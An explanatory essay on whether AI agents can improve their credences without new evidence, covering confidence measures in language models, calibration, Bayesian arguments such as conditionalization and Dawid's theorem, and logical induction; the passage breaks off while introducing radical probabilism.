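# Can an AI agent correct its beliefs without new evidence?

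## What counts as a belief, as new evidence and as a correction?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses each step based on what has happened so far. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Agents make mistakes, such as misstating a date, miscalculating or misjudging what will happen next week. The usual remedy is to check by running the program, opening the source or asking somebody. Often the agent can't do this, because the event may lie in the future, the check may be too expensive, or the agent may have no access to anything outside itself. It can still use the information it already has, for instance by thinking longer, answering again or lowering its confidence.

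Researchers disagree about whether any of this removes errors, and part of the disagreement is over what the terms mean. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found that many studies did not define their question precisely enough for their experiments to answer it.

### Credence, and where to find it in a language model

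A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. A credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false.

Researchers look for a language model's credences in three places.

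One measure of a model's belief is the probability it gives to an answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and researchers with access to those probabilities can read them directly. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as an example. A researcher asks the model whether the claim is true or false, and if "True" gets a probability of 75%, takes that as the model's credence. When an answer is several words long, researchers often ask the question many times instead and count the answers. If 95 of 100 answers name Fincher, the estimated credence is about 95%.

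The second is the confidence that the model states in words, such as "75%" or "fairly confident", when someone asks how sure it is. Users of commercial systems usually have no other way to judge how confident the model is.

The third is the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. Researchers read them by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and leaves the model unchanged (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*).

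These measures can disagree badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 on individual questions (0 would mean no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between the same two measures in four models, including GPT-4o. In one of the four, they also trained probes on the activations just before the answer. The probes recovered much of both measures, and neither measure added much to the information in the activations, so Kumaran and colleagues regard both as partial readings of a richer internal state.

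A model's stated confidence can vary with the format in which it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. The number correlated with the label at only 0.126, and did not correlate positively with the choice to answer. Under that scoring, an agent gains on average by answering whenever its credence exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where they had claimed 90% or higher. Small models seem especially prone to unfounded claims of certainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models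 of three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

Most studies measure only one of these things, as Ghosh and colleagues note, and often treat it as a stand-in for the rest. Direct comparisons also conflict. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites some work in which stated confidence is better calibrated and other work in which token probabilities do better on less common questions. It adds that the result can depend on how the comparison is set up.

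Each measure also has weaknesses of its own. Keeling and Street point out that output probabilities depend on the temperature, a number set by the user that sharpens or flattens them, so a model looks surer of the same answer at a low temperature than at a high one. They suggest the value used in training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice. Output probabilities also apply to strings of text rather than to claims. A stated percentage is itself a sample, so the next request may produce a different one. A probe's output depends on what its makers trained it to predict. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether an answer was correct, while Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model's own sampled answers would disagree with one another. The literature treats both as "internal confidence", although they measure quite different things.

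Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences in the sense that people do, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Experimenters mostly avoid the question. For instance, *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) counts whatever the model's output expresses as a belief and has a second model score it between 0 and 1. This is enough for studying errors, since any such number can be compared with the truth, but a result about one measure may not hold for another. A procedure that gets a model to write "60%" instead of "95%" may leave its answer probabilities unchanged.

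### New evidence and its hard cases

New evidence is information from outside the agent that it did not already have, such as an observation, a tool result, a label or another person's report. Evidence used to judge an answer, such as a test result, a proof checker's output or a known correct answer, is an external signal. Surveys of the field make roughly the same distinction. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), for example, separates a model's feedback to itself from feedback from people, other trained models, tools, knowledge sources or outside metrics. Typical cases are easy to classify, but some are not.

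Among tool results, a thermometer reading is plainly new evidence. A calculator's output is a less clear case, because it follows from the numbers the agent typed in, and a faster thinker could have worked it out without it. It still counts as new evidence, since the agent did not have the result and the calculator does not make the same mistakes as the agent. Kamoi and colleagues likewise class code interpreters and proof assistants as external.

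A retrieved page counts as new evidence to the extent that it contains something the agent lacked. A page that the model absorbed almost word for word in training adds little, and one that the agent wrote itself last week adds nothing. Kamoi and colleagues point out that if an agent can use a search engine only while revising, any improvement in its answers may be due to the search engine, which could have helped just as much with the first answer.

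Some of the agent's own earlier notes contain evidence, and others contain only conclusions. If a note records an observation ("the test failed on line 40"), it can restore evidence that has dropped out of the agent's working text, but the agent should still count that evidence only once. A note that records a conclusion ("the bug is probably in the parser") contains only what the agent had already inferred.

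A second sample from the same model, given the same prompt, is not new evidence. It differs from the first because of a random draw, so the agent learns more from it about the spread of its own answers than about the world. An answer from a different model is closer to a second person's opinion. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which one model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another company, consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them.

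The last case is the unlabelled question, which arrives without its answer. It is a limited kind of observation, since the agent learns that somebody asked this question in these words. Ghosh and colleagues found that, on most of their factual question sets, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question predicted whether the model's answers would disagree about as well as a probe in the early layers did. But nothing in the question indicates which answer is right, so an unlabelled question does not count as new evidence about its own answer.

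Experiments also sometimes use labels almost unnoticed. Kamoi and colleagues found studies of self-correction that used the correct answers during revision. They set these studies aside as unrealistic because an agent in actual use doesn't have the correct answers.

### Changing an answer and changing a confidence

An agent can change its answer, say from Sydney to Canberra, or keep the answer and change how sure it is. Sometimes a change in confidence also changes the answer. On a yes-or-no question, an agent whose credence in "yes" falls from 0.6 to 0.4 switches its answer to no, but one whose credence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 still answers yes.

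Accuracy and calibration measure these two kinds of change. Accuracy is the share of questions that the agent gets right. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated agent holds with 80% confidence are true.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it keeps the same answers but lowers each stated confidence to 70%, its calibration becomes perfect, though 30 answers are still wrong.

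The model's credences have still improved, and the Brier score measures the improvement. The score is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over claims, and lower is better. A credence of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. When the model above drops its confidence from 90% to 70%, its average score falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

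Despite that gain, the cut moved the model's credence away from the truth on the 70 questions it got right, where its score worsened from 0.01 to 0.09 per question. On the 30 it got wrong, the score improved from 0.81 to 0.49. Calibration is a property of a whole set of claims, so it can improve even when the credences for most of those claims move away from the truth.

The model is also no better than before at telling which 30 answers are wrong. That is a separate skill, usually called discrimination. Suppose a second model also gets 70 out of 100 right. It claims 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and it claims 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. It is no better calibrated than the first model after its cut, but its Brier score is 0.17.

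Real measurements show the same split. Ghosh and colleagues compared their signals, after calibration, on 842 questions, about 28% of which the models had answered correctly. Stated confidence had a smaller calibration error than agreement among samples (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near 28% whatever the question. Agreement among samples had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) because it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A study that reported only calibration error would have ranked stated confidence higher.

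"Correction" can mean that a wrong answer became right, that an individual credence moved toward the truth, or that an agent's confidence levels, taken together, came to match how often it was right. None of these requires new information about the world. An agent that misreads new information may also gain nothing from it.

### Errors that vary and errors that recur

An error is variable if it changes from one attempt to the next, and systematic if it recurs in most attempts. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia fifteen times and answers Canberra twelve times and Sydney or Melbourne the other three, its errors are variable. If it answers Sydney fourteen times, it has a systematic error. Statisticians use the related terms variance, for the scatter of the attempts, and bias, for how far their average is from the correct answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits language models'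 errors on two multiple-choice tests into bias and variance.

Tan and colleagues use a stricter test. They take the model's most likely answer, draw fifteen more at random, and call an error self-consistent only if all sixteen mean the same thing. Fourteen Sydneys and one Canberra would count as inconsistent, so their figures leave out some errors that are systematic in the looser sense. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more alike and raises the count of self-consistent errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with one to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

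How confident a model is in a systematic error depends on how we measure belief. If we measure its confidence by how often it gives an answer, a systematic error is a confident error by definition. But the model may state low confidence in an answer that it gives every time.

### What an agent can do without observing anything

An agent that receives no new evidence can still perform seven operations. In practice, a single long stretch of reasoning may combine several of them.

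- Rescaling confidence. The agent applies one rule to all its credences, for example by pulling each of them some way toward 50%. The common method for language models, temperature scaling, keeps the order of the candidate answers, so the favourite stays the favourite.
- Reconciling beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. The two ought to sum to 1, so at least one of them has to move.
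- Computing further. The agent works out what follows from what it already knows. Whether 8,051 is a prime number is settled by arithmetic, and an agent that has not done the arithmetic can still be unsure. (It is 83 times 97.)
- Sampling itself. The agent answers the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer, a method known as self-consistency.
- Rereading. The agent looks over its answer and revises it with no external signal. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tests it on reasoning problems. Kamoi and colleagues keep it apart from self-consistency, which picks among answers and rewrites none.
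- Inspecting its internal states. The agent, or a probe attached to it, reads the activations for signs of doubt that the written answer does not show. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes up a nearby question, whether a model's stated confidence only repeats its token probabilities or draws on a fuller assessment of the answer.
- Training on its own output. The agent generates answers, selects some of them by a standard of its own, such as how often they recur, and adjusts its network to make answers like these more probable. This alters the network itself, and so also how the agent will answer questions it has not yet met.

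## Why would an ideal reasoner never change its mind without new evidence?

In philosophy and statistics, the standard model of an ideal reasoner is a Bayesian, whose credences always obey the laws of probability and are revised by one fixed rule when evidence arrives. None of the seven operations above would change a Bayesian's credences, because they already agree with one another, it has nothing left to work out, and it would regard rescaling them as a mistake. Four arguments with different premises support this conclusion.

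### Conditionalization

The fixed rule is conditionalization. When an agent learns E and nothing else, its new credence in a claim H becomes its old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the rule into two steps. The agent drops to zero its credence in every possibility that the evidence E rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Suppose an agent investigating a software failure has a credence of 0.5 that the fault is in the parser, 0.3 that it is in the cache and 0.2 that the test itself is wrong. It switches the cache off and the failure persists, so its credence in a cache fault drops to 0. Dividing the other two credences by their sum, 0.7, gives about 0.71 for the parser and 0.29 for the test. The parser is still two and a half times as probable as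 a bad test, because the new evidence fits both equally well.

Learning nothing is equivalent to learning something that is true in every possibility. The agent has no credence to set to zero, so its credences still sum to 1. The common factor used to rescale them is therefore 1, which leaves every credence unchanged.

This conclusion also assumes that no other kind of change is rational. Dormandy (2012) explicitly adopts this premise in *Rationality*. She holds that a change of credence is rational only as a response to evidence, and that the only appropriate response is to conditionalize. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, whom she criticises, endorses conditionalization but denies that rationality requires it.

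One defence of the premise uses bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a claim today and will have 0.8 tomorrow, although it will learn nothing in between, and that it will buy or sell a bet at whatever price its credence makes fair. A bookmaker who knows this can pay the agent $60 today for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, then sell the ticket back tomorrow for $80. The agent loses $20 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, somebody who hates gambling may reasonably refuse bets that match their credences, and a sure loss of money seems a practical reason for a rule about belief, not one to do with truth.

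### The martingale property

Conditionalization also limits what an agent can expect of its own future credences. Suppose it will run a test tomorrow with possible results E1 to En, exactly one of which will occur. By the law of total probability,

P(H) = P(E1) × P(H | E1) + … + P(En) × P(H | En)

If the result is E1, an agent that conditionalizes will have credence P(H | E1) tomorrow, and likewise for the other results. So the right-hand side is the average of the credences the agent might have tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. This average equals today's credence, and this equality is called the martingale property.

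For example, an agent might have a credence of 0.3 that a patch fixes a bug. It thinks a test has a 40% chance of passing, which would raise its credence to 0.6, and a 60% chance of failing, which would lower it to 0.1. Either result would change its credence, but the average it expects is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as its current credence. If it expected an average of 0.5, its credence should already be 0.5. Likewise, if it expects to be more confident after thinking the matter over, it should already be more confident.

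The property is weaker than conditionalization. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, then raises its credence by 0.1 on heads and lowers it by 0.1 on tails. The toss gives it no reason to change its credence, yet its expected credence tomorrow still equals its credence today. So the absence of predictable drift doesn't prove that an agent responds only to evidence. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues measures predictable drift in language models.

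The derivation also assumes that the agent expects to conditionalize tomorrow. If a driver knows that six drinks will make him certain he can get home safely, that gives him no reason to be more certain of it now.

### Immodesty

The philosopher David Lewis used the word "immodest" in 1971 for a method of reasoning that rates itself at least as accurate as any rival. A single credence can be immodest in much the same sense. Suppose an agent has credence p in a claim and wonders how well it would do by reporting some number q instead. Under the Brier score, it expects to pay (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p:

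p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the agent's uncertainty about the claim and does not depend on q. The term (p − q)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.8 therefore expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 0.8, and 0.20 from reporting either 0.6 or 1. The coin-tossing agent expects to lose 0.01 by tossing the coin, whichever way it lands.

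A scoring rule is strictly proper if an agent, whatever its credence, expects a better score from reporting that credence than from reporting any other. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the credence the agent gave to the actual outcome. The absolute distance between credence and outcome is not strictly proper, because an agent with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 from reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 from reporting 1. The agent would therefore want to become certain without any evidence.

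The argument therefore needs a reason to prefer strictly proper rules. The philosopher James Joyce offered one in 2009. He argued that any coherent credence could be the right one to have given some body of evidence, so a measure of accuracy shouldn't lead someone who holds that credence to expect another to be more accurate. Allan Gibbard doubted that a concern for truth alone commits anyone to such rules, and defended them on the grounds that credences are valuable as guides to action.

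### The data-processing inequality

The next argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, and is about how much information an agent has rather than its opinion of its own credences, the subject of the first three arguments.

Let X be some fact about the world, D all the data an agent has, and Z anything it produces from D, such as a summary, a chain of reasoning or a fresh sample of its answer. The mutual information I(X; D) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning D reduces uncertainty about X. One can split the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

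I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

Z depends on X only through D, so it adds nothing about X once D is known, and the second term on the left is zero. No term can be negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; D). This bound still holds if Z also depends on random numbers, provided they are unrelated to X.

Suppose rain and no rain are equally likely, and a sensor reports the weather correctly 90% of the time. Its reading carries about 0.53 bits of information about the weather. If the agent miscopies the reading into its notes one time in ten, the notes match the weather only 82% of the time and carry about 0.32 bits, and the agent can't recover the lost information by rereading them.

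For a language model, D includes everything the network retains from training as well as the text in front of it. The inequality limits what the model can achieve with D, but a model that uses D badly may be far below that limit. Further processing could improve its answers a great deal without adding information about the world. The inequality rules out improvement only for an agent that already uses its data as well as possible, as the ideal reasoner does.

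### A change can look worse and be better

The overconfident model from the previous section improved its Brier score by cutting its confidence from 90% to 70%. But judged by its original credence of 0.9, the cut looks like a mistake. Its expected score is 0.09 if it stays at 0.9, and 0.09 + (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.13, which is worse, if it cuts to 0.7. The arithmetic is correct, but both expected scores are calculated from the 0.9 credence, which is wrong.

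So immodesty shows that a change would look bad to the agent. To conclude that the change would be bad, we also need the premise that the agent's credences are about right. Conditionalization and the martingale property are limited in the same way, because both start from the agent's present credences. *Reflective Bayesianism*, an essay on the assumptions behind Bayesian reasoning, makes a similar point. A reasoner that has spelled out its probabilities in full shouldn't think that any other set it has spelled out is better, but it would be a mistake to infer that no better set exists. The reasoner can consistently believe that somebody else knows more without knowing what that person believes.

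### Can a Bayesian doubt its own calibration?

The statistician Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that, under certain conditions, an ideal reasoner can't suspect that its credences are miscalibrated. Such a suspicion might otherwise give it a reason to adjust them.

Dawid considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain for each following day and sees the outcome before making the next forecast. Someone picks out days to check, such as those with a forecast near 30%, using any rule that relies only on information available before each day. Dawid compares the share of these days on which it rained with the average forecast for them. If the rule picks out infinitely many days, a coherent forecaster gives probability 1 to the gap between the two shrinking to zero.

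Dawid's proof uses the martingale property, which means that the expected difference between outcome and forecast is zero given what the forecaster knows the day before. Dawid divides the difference on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. The variance of each difference is at most 1/4, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the variance of the running total never exceeds π²/24. By a standard theorem, such a total converges to a finite value with probability 1, which is possible only if the average difference goes to zero.

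Suppose that each day the forecaster also names a temperature that he thinks the next day's reading is equally likely to exceed or not. By his own credences, whether each reading exceeds his figure is like an independent toss of a fair coin. Oddly, even if the readings exceed his figures on 80% of days for years, he still has no reason to doubt the next figure he names. Dawid wrote, "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent."

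Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, and he was reluctant to accept a theory that gives probability zero to something that may well happen. He thought a forecaster should treat his own credences like a statistical program, and modify or replace them when their track record is poor. He admitted that this would be incoherent and was not guaranteed to improve the forecasts.

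The theorem requires the forecaster to see the outcomes, but an agent without new evidence doesn't see them. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews what happens without that feedback. An agent that regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be well calibrated on them only if it also regards them as independent. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (Harrison, 1977) had argued that people unsure of their own calibration never see any two events as independent, because they think that if many of their answers turn out wrong, the next one probably will too. An agent with no feedback can therefore be coherent and still doubt its calibration. But this doubt gives it no direction in which to adjust its beliefs, because, as *Reflective Bayesianism* points out, one can believe oneself miscalibrated without believing that one is too confident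 or not confident enough.

Where there is feedback, the certainty can be badly misplaced. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecasting system, some pattern of weather would leave it miscalibrated. For example, it might snow exactly on the days when the forecaster gives snow a probability below 50%.

The philosopher Gordon Belot went further in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013). He imagines two players who take turns adding a finite stretch of days to an endless record of snowy and snowless days. The second player always adds days that contradict the forecast, and keeps going until the average error on either the high or the low forecasts exceeds 0.25. The second player can do this on every turn, whatever the first player does, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. The records on which a given forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set, which is a standard topological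 notion of a negligibly small set. Failure is typical in this sense, although every Bayesian forecaster gives it probability zero.

Belot's main criticism, in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), concerns a broader kind of confidence ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). An agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones, digit by digit, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic. Any finite run of digits is consistent with both answers. The agent is open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would change its answer. One can show such an agent digits from a periodic string until its credence in "periodic" rises above one half, then digits from a non-periodic string until it falls below, and repeat this forever. Belot proves that open-minded agents fail to settle on the right answer for typical strings, and that every Bayesian agent fails for infinitely many. Yet every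 Bayesian agent is certain in advance that it will end up with the right answer. Belot concludes that Bayesian theory forbids a reasonable modesty.

Some replies challenge Belot's use of "typical". In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) call the topological conditions behind his criticism self-defeating, because the conditions themselves require extreme credences. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of a fair coin in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. Anyone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that heads will come up half the time in the long run, yet the sequences in which this happens also form a meagre set. If it were irrational to be certain of a meagre set, it would be irrational to think any coin fair. But Nielsen and Stewart read Belot as claiming only that an agent should be permitted to doubt that it will reach the truth,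 which they think doesn't require banning such certainty.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, gives up countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The convergence theorem depends on this rule, so a Bayesian who drops it may be as humble as he likes about whether his beliefs will converge to the truth. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, thinks most of the worry goes away if we read the theorem as a claim about a large but finite number of observations. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency altogether as a standard for judging the probability of an event.

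The fair coin is a good reason not to treat topological size as a guide to what will happen, but it does not answer Dawid's own complaint. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane, who was not troubled by the theorem, observed that coherence is a very mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent and so, by Dawid's theorem, is certain of being well calibrated. Good and bad forecasters share that certainty, so it is not evidence that a forecaster is calibrated.

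### What the arguments assume

The case against changing one's mind without evidence depends on three assumptions about the agent.

- Its credences are coherent. An agent whose credences conflict has no single set of probabilities with which to work out what it expects. Dormandy notes that Bayesian theory tells such an agent to fix the problem at once, but not which of infinitely many ways to choose.
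- It already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, however long the proof, so full coherence includes this assumption.
- It knows its own credences, present and past. Immodesty compares a possible report with the agent's actual credence, and an agent that misreads its credence may compare it with the wrong number. In language models, different measures of confidence often disagree, as the previous section described. Kadane adds that Dawid's set-up requires a perfect memory.

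Actual agents fall short on all three assumptions, but no physical agent can know all the logical consequences of its data, because its time and memory are finite. *Reflective Bayesianism* finds no way to justify the view that one can't gain information without observing, except for a reasoner with unbounded computing power. Its example is factoring numbers. An agent that is 50% confident that 10,403 is prime expects a Brier score of 0.25 from its own credence. It expects a score near zero from a reliable factoring program's answer, even though it doesn't yet know that answer. The digits already determine whether the number is prime, so running the program adds no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, but it does resolve the agent's logical uncertainty, which an ideal reasoner never has.

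## What can a reasoner with limited computing power learn by thinking longer?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) contrasts it with uncertainty about the world, using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss they didn't see, and no amount of thinking will tell them how the coin landed. They may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they haven't had time to work it out, which they could do by thinking alone.

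Coherence requires an ideal reasoner to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, but real reasoners start out unsure and have to calculate it.

### Is 8,051 prime?

An agent that can do short divisions is given only the digits of 8,051. About one in ln N numbers close to N is prime, and ln 8,051 is about 9, so the agent starts with a credence of 0.11 that 8,051 is prime. It then looks for small factors. The last digit rules out 2 and 5, the digit sum of 14 rules out 3, and division by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

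Every prime of this size passes all these tests, so each pass makes it more likely that the number is prime. Conditionalization makes the new credence equal to the old one divided by the chance of passing.

| Factor tested | Chance of passing | Credence before | Credence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

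A failed test would have lowered the credence to 0. Before dividing by 7, the agent sees a 6/7 chance of moving to 0.49 and a 1/7 chance of moving to 0. The average is 0.42, its current credence, so this step satisfies the martingale property, as do the other three.

The agent then notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, and its credence that the number is prime drops to 0. This also respects the martingale property, because when its credence was 0.49, the agent gave a 49% chance that a complete search would raise it to 1 and a 51% chance that the search would lower it to 0.

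The agent has corrected its belief without observing anything new, but every test the number passed along the way moved the agent's credence further from the truth. If the agent had missed the shortcut and kept dividing, the number would have passed 22 tests in a row, and the same multiplication would have raised the agent's credence to about 0.89 just before it tried 83. Its Brier score on this claim would have worsened from 0.01 to 0.80. Sound calculation improves credences on average across many numbers, but it can make the credence for any one number worse until it finishes.

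The multiplication is also approximate, because it treats the tests as independent. For a number that passes every test up to 89, it gives a credence of 0.91. The correct credence is 1, since a composite number of this size must have a prime factor of 89 or less.

### Credences that change through calculation

The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherent credences require knowledge of every logical truth. He later called a probability that changes through calculation alone a "dynamic probability", and applied the idea to computer chess. The rules and the position on the board determine whether White can force a win, but a player's credence still shifts as they examine more moves. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory to account for the effort of thinking.

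In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard of coherence. It allows someone to be more confident of A than of B until they prove that A implies B. They must then be at least as confident of B as of A. By this standard, the agent above did nothing wrong in holding a credence of 0.49 before it found the factors.

Hacking also wanted to weaken the Dutch book argument. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can be sure of winning by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. For example, a bookmaker who has factored 8,051 can make money from the agent by buying and selling bets on its factors. This shows that the agent is ignorant, but hardly that it is irrational.

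Garrabrant and colleagues object that Hacking's proposal doesn't explain what the credence should be before the proof is found. The density of primes gives a starting point for 8,051, but most conjectures have no comparable statistic. Their example is a bound on the gaps between primes that the mathematician Yitang Zhang published in 2014. The result made them want to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but they had no rule for how much to raise it.

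### How logical induction works

Their own proposal, logical induction, treats credences as prices in a market. It has four parts.

- A source of proofs. A slow program publishes theorems over time. On day n, for instance, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- Prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 49 cents represents a credence of 0.49.
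- Traders. A trader is a procedure that works out each day what to buy and sell, given the prices so far. It must do so in polynomial time, which means that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- Exploitation. On any day, the theorems published so far leave open various possibilities about which sentences are true, and a trader's holdings have some value in each. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit.

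A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and after that it gains 50 cents every day. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 50 cents forever.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose a theorem proves that at least one of two sentences is true, and shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 together and are worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true. A trader who could repeat this purchase forever would exploit the market, so the prices must eventually reflect the logical relation between the sentences.

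The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, in which the bookmaker also has limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet it. The algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives each one budgets and merges them into one large trader. Each day it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

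Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would leave no stable price, but a trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling must do neither at some price.

### What logical induction guarantees

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices are also coherent, in that every theorem has a price of 1, every contradiction has a price of 0, and the rest obey the laws of probability.

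A simpler program could achieve part of this by giving every sentence a probability of 0 until a proof turns up. Logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, if a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, a logical inductor comes to expect one of these three outputs on the nth input by about day n, however long the program would take to run. If it can't find a pattern in some distant digits of π, it gives each a 10% chance of being a 7.

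Logical inductors are calibrated, with one qualification. Suppose a logical inductor gives about 80% credence to infinitely many sentences in a series that proofs will eventually settle. If the share of those sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%, but the share may never settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π makes a whole batch true or false. The right credence in each sentence is 50%, but each batch outnumbers all the earlier ones combined, so the share of true sentences keeps swinging between high and low.

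This calibration depends on feedback from proofs, which eventually show which of the earlier sentences were true. An agent can't learn by thinking whether its weather forecasts came true, but it can work out the answers to arithmetic questions and check how often it was right.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later self. Its credence today approaches the credence it expects to have later, so the martingale property holds in the limit even though the changes come partly from longer thinking. Roughly, its credence in a claim today, conditional on its later credence being above 0.95, is at least 0.95. The precise theorem allows for paradoxical sentences about the reasoner's own credences.

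All these results concern the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices for the first million days were nonsense. No general algorithm can calculate how long the price of a given theorem will take to come close to 1. If an algorithm could do this for all sentences, one could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that "logical inductors are not intended for practical use." Their algorithm is extremely slow, and it doesn't choose which questions to think about. They prove that a limited reasoner's credences can improve in an orderly way as it computes, but they don't show that any existing agent's credences do.

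### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey reached a similar position, which he called radical probabilism, for reasons unrelated to computing power. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, reconstructs it in *Radical Probabilism* (2020). A radical probabilist has coherent credences at any one time, but may change them for reasons other than learning an observation with certainty.

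Jeffrey began with uncertain observations. Somebody who sees a cloth in dim light may become 80% confident that it is red without being able to name anything they learned for certain. If q is the new credence in E, and E changes nothing about how strongly it supports H, Jeffrey's rule is

P_new(H) = q × P_old(H | E) + (1 − q) × P_old(H | not E)

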